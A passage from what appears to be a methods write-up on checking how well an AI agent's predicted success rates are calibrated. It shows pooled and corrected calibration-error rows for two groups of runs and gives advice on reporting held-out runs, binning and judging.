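| Pooled | B | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 (0.17 to 0.21) | 0.825 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.19 |
| Pooled | A and B | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) | 0.825 | 0.161 | 0.250 | 0.00 |
| Corrected | A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) | 0.825 | 0.115 | 0.160 | 0.00 |
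| Corrected | B | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) | 0.825 | 0.115 | 0.160 | 0.00 |
| Corrected | A and B | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.912 | 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.00 |

Real samples wouldn't match the expected frequencies exactly, so the ECEs of zero would be about 0.01 to 0.02. The team should compute the corrected rows on runs that it didn't use to estimate the success rates. Beneath the table, it should record how it chose the runs and set the bins, who or what judged the outcomes, and the agent's version and settings. If it also groups runs by difficulty, each group gets its own row with the same columns.
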